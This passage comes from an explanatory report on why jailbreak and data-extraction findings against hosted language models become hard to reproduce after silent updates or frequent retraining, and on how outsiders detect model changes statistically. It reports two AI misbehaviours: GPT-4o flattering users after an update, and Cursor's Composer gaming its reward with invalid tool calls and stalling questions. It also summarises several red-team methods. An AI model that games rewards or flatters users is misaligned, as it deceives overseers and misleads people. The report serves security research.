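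The best way to check the original test for a mistake is to read the model's answers. If the first researcher saved them, others can see whether the successes were real or whether, for example, a search for refusal phrases counted nonsense as compliance. Readers can't check this if a report includes only a success rate.

When an attack works for one researcher and fails for another, they can check for a difference in method by both running it again on the same day, each in their own way. If their results still differ, they are probably doing something differently, or the provider is giving their accounts different versions of the model. They can then exchange inputs, settings and graders one at a time until the results agree.

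If both now fail and the saved answers show real successes, the most likely explanation is a change in the model or something around it. This is still an inference, because neither researcher can run the March system again. It would be supported by a provider's notice of a fix, or by a statistical test showing that the service's ordinary answers had also changed since March.

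## What happens to a reported attack when the provider updates the model silently?

A provider that learns of an attack can remove the weakness behind it or only block the example in the report. It may also change the model for unrelated reasons and stop the attack by accident. Any of these changes can make the model refuse an attack that used to work, and a later update can make the attack work again.

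### Three changes behind the same refusal

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, and a month later the model refuses the same input often enough to rule out chance. The provider may have fixed the cause by retraining the model to refuse the forbidden request however people phrase it. It may have added a filter that recognises the published input. Or it may have rewritten the system prompt to improve the model's tone and, in doing so, broken a jailbreak that depended on exact wording.

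The researcher cannot tell from a refusal whether the model or a filter produced it, because a filter may return the same apology that the model would have written. Trying the attack in new wordings is more informative.

| What the provider did | Original input | Reworded input | What could go wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the cause | Refused | Refused | Further training weakens the fix |
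| Filtered the published example | Refused | Often works | Attackers find a new wording |
| Made an unrelated change | Refused | May work | Another unrelated change restores the attack |

A broad filter can also block many rewordings, and a retrained model may still be vulnerable to a few. The test can therefore make one explanation more likely than another, but it can't prove which is correct.

### Jailbreaks that failed even with harmless questions

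*Do Anything Now* (2023) measured how jailbreaks shared online fared on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording and took five from each of the 11 main groups. They combined these 55 with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's rules forbade, asking each question five times.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Questions asked directly | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
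|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered many of the direct questions, such as those about political lobbying, and it answered just as many in November as in March, so it had not become more cautious about the topics themselves. But in November, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The November snapshot refused even when the researchers combined these jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

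Automatically rewording the jailbreaks restored part of their lost success. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best jailbreak reached 85.7%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original's success rate. Three lesser-known jailbreaks outside the 11 main groups still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

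These results are good evidence that the safeguard reacted to the wording of well-known jailbreaks. They don't show which layer OpenAI changed, because a model trained on those jailbreaks might also refuse prompts that contain them, even when the question is harmless.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tests the same three snapshots with a different set of hand-written jailbreaks. Their success rate fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then to 51.3%, a much smaller decline than in the first study. The different attacks may be enough to explain this difference, but the date of each test could also matter if the safeguard was outside the snapshot. The second study's own method, which generates new attacks for each model, succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three snapshots, so the updates had made old inputs less useful without making the model much harder to attack.

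### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known study of changing models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including 100 sensitive questions that the models were supposed to refuse. They asked each question plainly and then inside a popular role-play jailbreak, and labelled the answers to the plain questions by hand.

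GPT-4 answered 21% of the plain questions in March and 5% in June. With the jailbreak, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8% on the plain questions and fell only from 100% to 96% with the jailbreak. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's fall under the jailbreak is about 35 to 59 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GPT-3.5's four-point fall could easily be chance. Both models powered ChatGPT, so readers of a report that named only "ChatGPT" could not have told whether the attack was still a serious problem.

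Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but most public attention went to their finding that the model had become worse at identifying prime numbers. In July 2023 the programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and suggested that the lack of release notes might matter more.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". In most cases neither did the arithmetic. The revised study mixes primes with composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results differ partly because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small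 factors, which are easier to recognise. The June model also called almost every number composite in the revised study.

They argued that a model's behaviour can change while its capability stays the same. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model behaves, and providers do it regularly. In the coding test, for example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June model had begun to put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed the tests. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the researchers, said it was very difficult to tell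 whether the models were improving or declining in general.

If fine-tuning changed only GPT-4's behaviour and not its capabilities, the June model could probably still produce the forbidden answers it refused to give, and a different jailbreak might elicit them.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that customers could request by name, so strictly speaking they did not observe a silent update. The named snapshots also let critics check the work quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had the published questions and answers and could still query the March model.

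### Extracting ChatGPT's training data

In July 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely when given a simple kind of request. They worked out that it was abandoning its chat style and sometimes repeating passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited the usual 90 days and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) on 28 November.

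The researchers spent about $200 to extract several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. In their strongest test, more than 5% of ChatGPT's output consisted of exact copies of training data at least 50 tokens long. To confirm that the model had not just generated plausible text, they downloaded about 10 terabytes of internet data from before ChatGPT's release and searched it for matching passages.

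The accompanying post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes an exploit from a vulnerability. The exploit was the particular request used to extract the data, and OpenAI could stop it with a filter or by training the model to refuse such requests. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised a good deal of its training data and that an unusual request could undo the training that normally kept this hidden. Blocking one request would leave the memorised text in the weights, where other exploits might reach it.

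Journalists who tried the attack after publication either got different output or found ChatGPT working normally, according to CPO Magazine. OpenAI had reportedly patched the problem but made no public statement. Readers who got a normal answer could not tell whether OpenAI had addressed the memorisation or only the request that exposed it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later peer-reviewed version, presents two attacks that recover thousands of training examples. One would expect a second way to extract the data if the underlying problem was memorisation rather than the particular request.

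The original finding is easier to verify after the patch than most because the researchers had saved ChatGPT's output. Anyone can compare the 100 long passages they published with older web pages, and a match that long is almost certainly not a coincidence. A saved answer to a jailbreak is weaker evidence because there is usually no outside text to compare it with.

### Stealing part of a model

In another case, the providers' response is on record. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer is the table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible token. The attack also revealed the models' hidden dimension, the number of values in that internal state, which roughly indicates a model's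 size. The researchers also measured the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

The attack worked on APIs that returned detailed token probabilities or let customers adjust the probabilities of chosen tokens. After the researchers disclosed it, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. These changes limited what any attacker could learn from the API, so they came closer to fixing the cause than a filter for one published input would have. The last layer remained in place, however, and a new way of reading the scores might expose it again.

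The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, worked with OpenAI to confirm the result and then deleted the data. Outsiders therefore have neither the extracted numbers nor the old API, and have to rely on the paper and on the fact that the two providers acted on it. The method can still be checked, because Carlini and colleagues also ran it on six downloadable models, and anyone can repeat those tests. For five of the models, the hidden dimension they measured was within one of the correct value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of the published 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

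### An accident of the calendar

An attack can stop working even though neither the provider nor the researcher has deliberately changed anything. For many models, software automatically adds the current date to the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the date's influence on six downloadable models. They always selected the most probable token and kept the rest of the setup fixed. Repeating a test with the same date always gave identical answers, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

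Across four ordinary benchmarks, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. Of the successful jailbreaks reproduced on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, between 15% and 32% failed under another plausible date. Changing the date also altered some of the AI graders' verdicts, so both the model's response and the grader's verdict can change in a retest.

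Nobody has shown effects of this size in a large hosted model, and a more capable model may be less sensitive to the date. This still matters because a provider can insert the date on its own servers, where customers neither see nor control it. A jailbreak that fails one day because of the date might work again the next. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixed the date by default. They also looked at 16 published papers whose models received the current date, and none stated what it was.

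### Old attacks on newer models

Published retests are uncommon. According to *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most studies test models at a single point in time. The few studies that compare versions suggest that fixed inputs lose effectiveness faster than methods that generate new ones.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) gives the closest view of updates as customers experience them. It tested attacks on the aliases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, after GPT-3.5 had moved to a new snapshot, the success rates of nearly all attacks began to fall. The update blocked hand-written jailbreaks and most of those that disguise the request, but three methods that generate or refine their own inputs stayed fairly stable. Results for GPT-4 barely changed during the study. GPT-3.5 results later fluctuated slightly, and the researchers suspected further unannounced updates,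 but variation between runs could also have caused this.

Several teams have rerun older attacks on more recent models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that they generally did worse on the newer ones. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than large ones, but only because they could not follow the more complicated attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), however, used an automated system to rebuild 30 attacks from their papers and run them against ten models, and 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. The strongest exceeded 90% on as many as eight. Someone who has the paper can therefore often recreate a working attack without the exact original inputs.

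Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI graders agreed that it was. Old fixed disguises and role-play templates had almost stopped working, succeeding in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco also tested all three models with two kinds of attack that write new inputs, and these succeeded more often.

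| Model | Search that refines its input | Single persuasive rewrite | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Persuasion had nearly stopped working on Fable 5, but it worked about 18 times as often on the next release, Fable 5.1. An update that revives a weakness would produce this pattern. The graders stayed the same, but Franco had switched to a newer AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of the rise may be due to a better attacker. Anthropic gave the two models different names, so anyone citing the results could specify the model. If Anthropic had made the same change without changing the name, people relying on the Fable 5 result would have had no warning.

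Google's downloadable Gemma models show a similar unevenness over four generations. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a program that evolves a varied set of attacks for each model. The success rate was 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but Gemma 3 did worst in every run. Inputs that worked on one generation worked on another in only 1.4% to 7.9% of cases. Replaying the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 2 would therefore have made Gemma 3 look safer, although it was easier to attack with new inputs.

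A retest also has to use the original grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that used less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when graded by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when graded by an AI judge. Changing the grader between tests could therefore make an unfixed vulnerability look fixed.

### How often researchers record the version

Researchers can look for such changes only if earlier papers identify the model tested. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 192 (91%) gave their prompts and 113 (53%) provided a code repository, but only 29 of the peer-reviewed papers (40%) and 33 of the preprints (23%) reported the model version. Even these counts overstate how many papers identified the model, because many that used the ChatGPT website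 reported only the dates of their experiments.

Researchers share the blame with providers when they don't report exactly which model they tested. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists "model ambiguity" among the common faults of security research on language models. It recommends that researchers report the full snapshot name and whether they used the API or the website.

A snapshot name alone is not enough to make a result reproducible. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Fucci, 2025) reports an attempt to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Thirteen were too incomplete to run, regardless of any change in the model. None of the other five reproduced fully, though two seemed partly reproducible.

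In their position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see silent updates as part of a wider problem in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. The field used to concentrate on small changes to images that made a model mislabel them. Researchers could state how large a change they allowed and easily count the wrong labels. With language models, an attacker can enter any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. If the provider also updates the model silently, researchers do not know which system they have attacked or whether a new defence is better than the last one.

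Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack with typical methods, but they see little improvement against the best attacks. The retests mostly support this view, since methods that adapt to the model still succeed. Their claim that meaningful comparison has become "nearly impossible" is too strong for models with dated snapshots, which made several of these comparisons possible. It fits better where the provider replaces filters around a snapshot, or where the old snapshot is no longer available.

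### Does the case for silent fixes justify leaving no record?

A provider that fixes a hosted model protects every user at once, because nobody has to replace an old copy. By contrast, people were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j four years after it was fixed. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. These are good reasons to host a model and fix it quickly, but they don't justify keeping the fix quiet, because it would protect users just as well if the provider announced it the next day.

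The argument for silence is that attackers can learn from a detailed announcement where the weakness was. If the provider has only filtered the published example, they can also learn that rewording it is worth trying, and the GPT-3.5 results suggest that they might not need many attempts. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that complex and partly secret defences have clearly helped to protect users from harmful content, but object that the same secrecy prevents rigorous testing. They point to earlier cases in which keeping researchers away from a system led to serious security breaches.

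Providers gain less from keeping a fix quiet as time passes. Attackers who were already using a jailbreak learn about the fix when the jailbreak stops working. In the training data and stolen layer cases, the researchers gave the providers time to respond and then published the attack in full. After that, attackers would have learned very little from a dated notice that the provider had changed something.

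Secrecy about a fix is easiest to defend when the underlying weakness will last for a long time. Memorised text may stay in a model until the provider replaces that model, and until then a notice admitting that the provider had blocked only one kind of request would be useful to attackers. The provider could still publish the date of the change and the models affected without describing the filter. This might confirm to attackers that a rumoured attack had been real, but a researcher whose replication failed in December would also learn that the system had changed since the attack was reported in August.

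A provider that withholds the details of an attack from the public can still keep a private record of the attack, the old configuration and the fix. Its staff could then repeat the test after each update. Without such a record, even the provider might not notice that an old attack had started to work again.

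## What does continuous retraining add to the problem?

Repeating a test after every update is manageable when a provider updates its model a few times a year, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has deployed newly trained weights several times a day. At that pace, a researcher may have only hours to test the version in which a flaw appeared, and each round of training can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

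### Releases, retraining and live learning

Most providers keep up to date by releasing new models often. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* shows that the company released three new model families in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. Each family had its own name, so anyone reporting a flaw could at least specify which family it was in.

A provider can also retrain a model on feedback from its users. It records how people respond to the model's answers, trains on those records and deploys the new weights, which then stay fixed until the next round. Cursor has described doing this continuously, and OpenAI has described using feedback from ChatGPT users in one update, on a much slower schedule. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, called Cursor's approach unusual and wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the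 work of paid labellers and released a named model every few months.

In live learning, conversations change a model's weights while people are using it. There is no good public evidence that any leading chatbot works this way. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 Transformer article, explains that developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, so telling the chatbot it did a good job does not change them. Claude can seem to remember a user because the service stores information from earlier chats in a separate database that the model can access. In June 2026, the podcaster Patel complained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies were still throwing away the data from their models' everyday work.

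*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why learning from use is difficult. The provider usually cannot see the user's working environment, and it rarely gets a numerical score for an answer. A code editor largely avoids both problems because it contains the user's code and can record whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. That may be why a coding company was early to retrain continuously.

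### Why retraining is unlike a code patch

When Apache's volunteers repaired Log4j, other programmers could read the changed lines and work out what the repair would affect. The effects of retraining a model can't be worked out this way. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. It may adjust billions of weights at once, most very slightly. Someone with the old and new weights could list every difference, but could not tell from the list whether the new model will refuse a particular request. The provider has to test the model to find out, and can easily miss a change it has no test for.

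Refusals seem especially easy to disturb. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites a series of studies since 2023 in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the starkest recent results. Fine-tuning two downloadable models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% on Qwen2.5-7B.

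That training also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss that a provider would probably notice before release. Safety problems would probably be harder to notice after training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of the harmful requests after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, while its knowledge score fell only to 65.3%. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 9.1% after the same 5,000 examples, so results for one model are a poor guide to another.

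Ten safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from the 100 harmless ones, bringing the unsafe share down to zero. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still computed a signal in favour of refusing, but that the signal in favour of answering had become stronger. A provider that includes safety examples in every round of retraining may avoid most of the problem. If it adds them only after noticing the damage, an attack could work for a few versions and then stop, and outsiders could not tell why.

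Other teams found smaller effects. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems still caused a substantial loss of safety in two downloadable models, though less than training on harmful material did. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data weakened refusals only modestly, but the loss was much larger when the data taught the model a general habit of answering where it would previously have refused. This matters for hosted models because a provider may have a good reason to train in that direction, such as complaints that its model refuses harmless questions. Wang's and Guo's teams both used Llama-3.1-8B and drew on versions of the same public collection of instructions, so differences in training and measurement probably explain much of the disagreement between their results. None of these experiments used a leading commercial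 model, and they don't show how often a provider's own retraining weakens safety.

Training can also change how a model writes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers can shift a model's language without limit, whereas training on example answers keeps the shift within a fixed bound. The drift differed in every training run, so a provider that had deleted old weights could not count on recreating them by repeating the same training.

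Small losses in safety may add up over many rounds of retraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a model's safety may drift during fine-tuning. Measuring that drift requires testing the model's safety under many small changes to its weights, which takes a lot of computation during training. A provider that retrains every few hours has a strong incentive to use quicker tests.

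### Tay, 2016

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of a chatbot that its maker presented as learning from the public. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016, and its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. BBC's *Tay* reported that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours to make "adjustments". Microsoft then apologised, and its head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability.

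Neither news report establishes what those users changed. Their messages may have altered the model's weights, or only added to the material it used to compose replies. In either case, someone reporting a flaw could have identified the system only as "Tay" at a particular time. To recreate that system, a second researcher would have needed the original model and every message that had influenced it by then.

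Testing a model that learns during use also changes it. A researcher's hundredth attack attempt would target a system that the first 99 had helped to shape. The attempts would not be independent, so the usual calculations for an attack success rate would not apply. Transformer considers frozen weights good for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every piece of feedback.

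### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI retrained the model behind ChatGPT much less often. In the year after it launched GPT-4o there in May 2024, it made five major updates, or about one every ten weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one of these updates made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

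OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

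The faulty model generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users went from the old weights to the new weights, then to the new weights with a different system prompt, and then back to the old weights.

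Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the public name was GPT-4o throughout. According to Willison (2025), ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o, so a dated API snapshot would not have identified the model either. The most exact label for a flaw report would have been "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" with the date and time. Even this would have been ambiguous during the rollout and rollback, when both versions were probably in use.

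OpenAI had kept the earlier weights and returned to them in the rollback, so a flaw found on 20 April may have become reproducible again by the end of the month. Outsiders could no longer test a flaw found only in the version of 26 April. OpenAI could tell the two versions apart, so it could have given them public labels. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes contained too little information and promised to announce even subtle updates.

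### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, which Grok's developer SpaceXAI had acquired by July 2026 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), publishes unusually exact figures for its retraining. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jain explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

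0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the training discourages suggestions that programmers are likely to reject.

The intervals are short because the method mathematically requires data from the model being trained. As soon as the weights change, the existing data come from an outdated version, so Cursor has to deploy each new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) before it can collect data for the next step. In 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

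*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests. It deploys the new checkpoint if the tests show no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could deploy up to 34 versions a week if it never paused. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

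The training also produced two behaviours that Cursor did not want. Composer sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for failing a task if it had made one. It began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

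Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample, since the users in the A/B test liked the faulty model. The method may suit coding better, because a programmer will often discover that code doesn't work and delete it, whereas a person who enjoys flattery may never press the thumbs-down button.

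A flaw report could have named Composer 1.5, Composer 2 or Composer 2.5, but neither of Cursor's posts on retraining mentions a public label for individual checkpoints. A user who noticed the broken tool calls could have recorded the time, but couldn't have shown them to anyone else after the fix. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from the open model Kimi K2.5. Outsiders can test Kimi K2.5 for the same flaw, but they can't reproduce what Cursor's training added.

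Frequent checkpoints also make it harder to measure an attack success rate. A researcher who needs several hundred attempts on a single version has to finish them within five hours, without knowing when the five hours began. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which might give two customers different weights at the same time.

### An illustrative calculation

How long a finding remains accurate depends on how often the provider updates the model and how much each update changes. Suppose, for illustration, that every update has a 10% chance of altering a reported result, for example by making a working attack fail. The share of reports still accurate after n updates is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 48% after seven updates.

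Seven updates take three and a half years at two updates a year, but only seven weeks at one a week. This comparison is probably unfair because weekly updates are likely to be smaller, so the table also includes lower chances.

| Updates | Chance that each alters a result | Half of reports out of date after about | Still accurate after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 10% | 3.5 years | 81% |
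| Weekly | 10% | 7 weeks | 0.4% |
| Weekly | 1% | 16 months | 59% |
| Weekly | 0.4% | 3.3 years | 81% |

Weekly updates do no more harm than twice-yearly ones if each weekly update is about 25 times less likely to alter a result. For a model with a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, half of all reports would still hold after a year only if each checkpoint had about a one in 2,500 chance of altering a result. Nobody has published a measurement of this chance for Composer or any other hosted model.

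The calculation assumes that every update has the same chance of altering a result, that updates act independently and that an altered result never returns. Providers often try to fix reported flaws, so those reports may go out of date sooner than the table suggests. Rollbacks can make an old report accurate again. A single large update can also make many reports out of date at once. An average is little help to someone who has to act on a particular report and needs to know whether the model has changed since the researcher tested it.

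## Can outsiders tell that a hosted model has changed?

Outsiders cannot inspect a hosted model, but they can compare its answers from two dates. This is called change detection, and it uses statistical tests to check whether the service's outputs now come from a different distribution. The cheapest methods cost less than a dollar a year per model and can detect very small changes to the weights. They are much less likely to detect a new filter, which may matter most to someone checking a jailbreak.

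Asking the model which version it is doesn't work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that downloadable models could name their family and developer, but correctly stated their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could usually make them claim to be a different company's model.

### Two samples and a null hypothesis

Suppose a researcher collects answers from a hosted model in March and again in June, with the same prompts and settings. The March answers come from a probability distribution P and the June answers from a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, or P = Q. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing*, and several later teams have adopted the approach. It works even when a model's answers vary randomly, because the test compares how often each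 answer appears and does not require any two answers to match.

The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. A researcher who reports a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical systems. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. Collecting more answers increases the power but costs more money.

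Continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule than the 5% significance level, because hourly tests at that level would produce about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed.

Outsiders also have to start collecting a model's answers early. Without answers from March, they can't later test whether the model changed between March and June.

### Repeated benchmarks

The oldest method is to give the model the same test at intervals and compare the scores, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Doing this often is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five hosted models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

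Benchmark scores also hide many changes because they reduce each answer to right or wrong. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of the same small Llama model that both scored below 10% on a programming test, although one wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote gibberish. Benchmarks usually take the model's most probable answer, so they can also miss a change in how often it gives less probable ones, such as those that a jailbreak with a 2% success rate depends on.

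### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, compares the text of the answers. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the two samples, the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

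Suppose two March answers share 12 tokens on average, two June answers also share 12, and a March answer and a June answer share only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero.

A permutation test can show whether a distance of 6 is unusually large. The researcher randomly splits the combined March and June answers into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a distance of at least 6. If the model has not changed, the dates should not matter, and the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones.

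With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models whose text carries a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern). It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. When Cai and colleagues tried the method on smaller quantised models, its power was below 20%.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company. All 31 offered Meta's Llama models, so the researchers could compare them with Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights. The researchers tested at the 1% level, so chance would explain fewer than one of these. Some endpoints were as far from the published weights as an entirely different model would have been.

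Outsiders have no published weights for a closed model, so they must compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. If the earlier answers were collected in March, for example, the test can show that the service has changed since then, but not that it was running the advertised model in March.

### Log probability tracking

A text answer shows only which tokens the service picked. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and these contain much more information. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to build a test that needs only a one-letter prompt and a one-token answer.

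They send the letter "x", ask for one token and its log probabilities, and repeat the request N times on each date. The letter is arbitrary. Changes such as fine-tuning or quantisation usually affect all of a model's weights, so they tend to show up even on an unrelated prompt. Longer prompts, of about 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages. For each token i, the researcher calculates its average log probability on the first date, āᵢ⁽¹⁾, and on the second, āᵢ⁽²⁾. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. In that case the researcher uses the lowest value in that response, since the missing one cannot be higher. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference over all n tokens seen:

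S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

A permutation test then shuffles the responses between the two dates and recalculates S each time:

p = (shuffles with a value at least as large as the real S) / (all shuffles)

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests on each date.

| Token | March values | March average | June values | June average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
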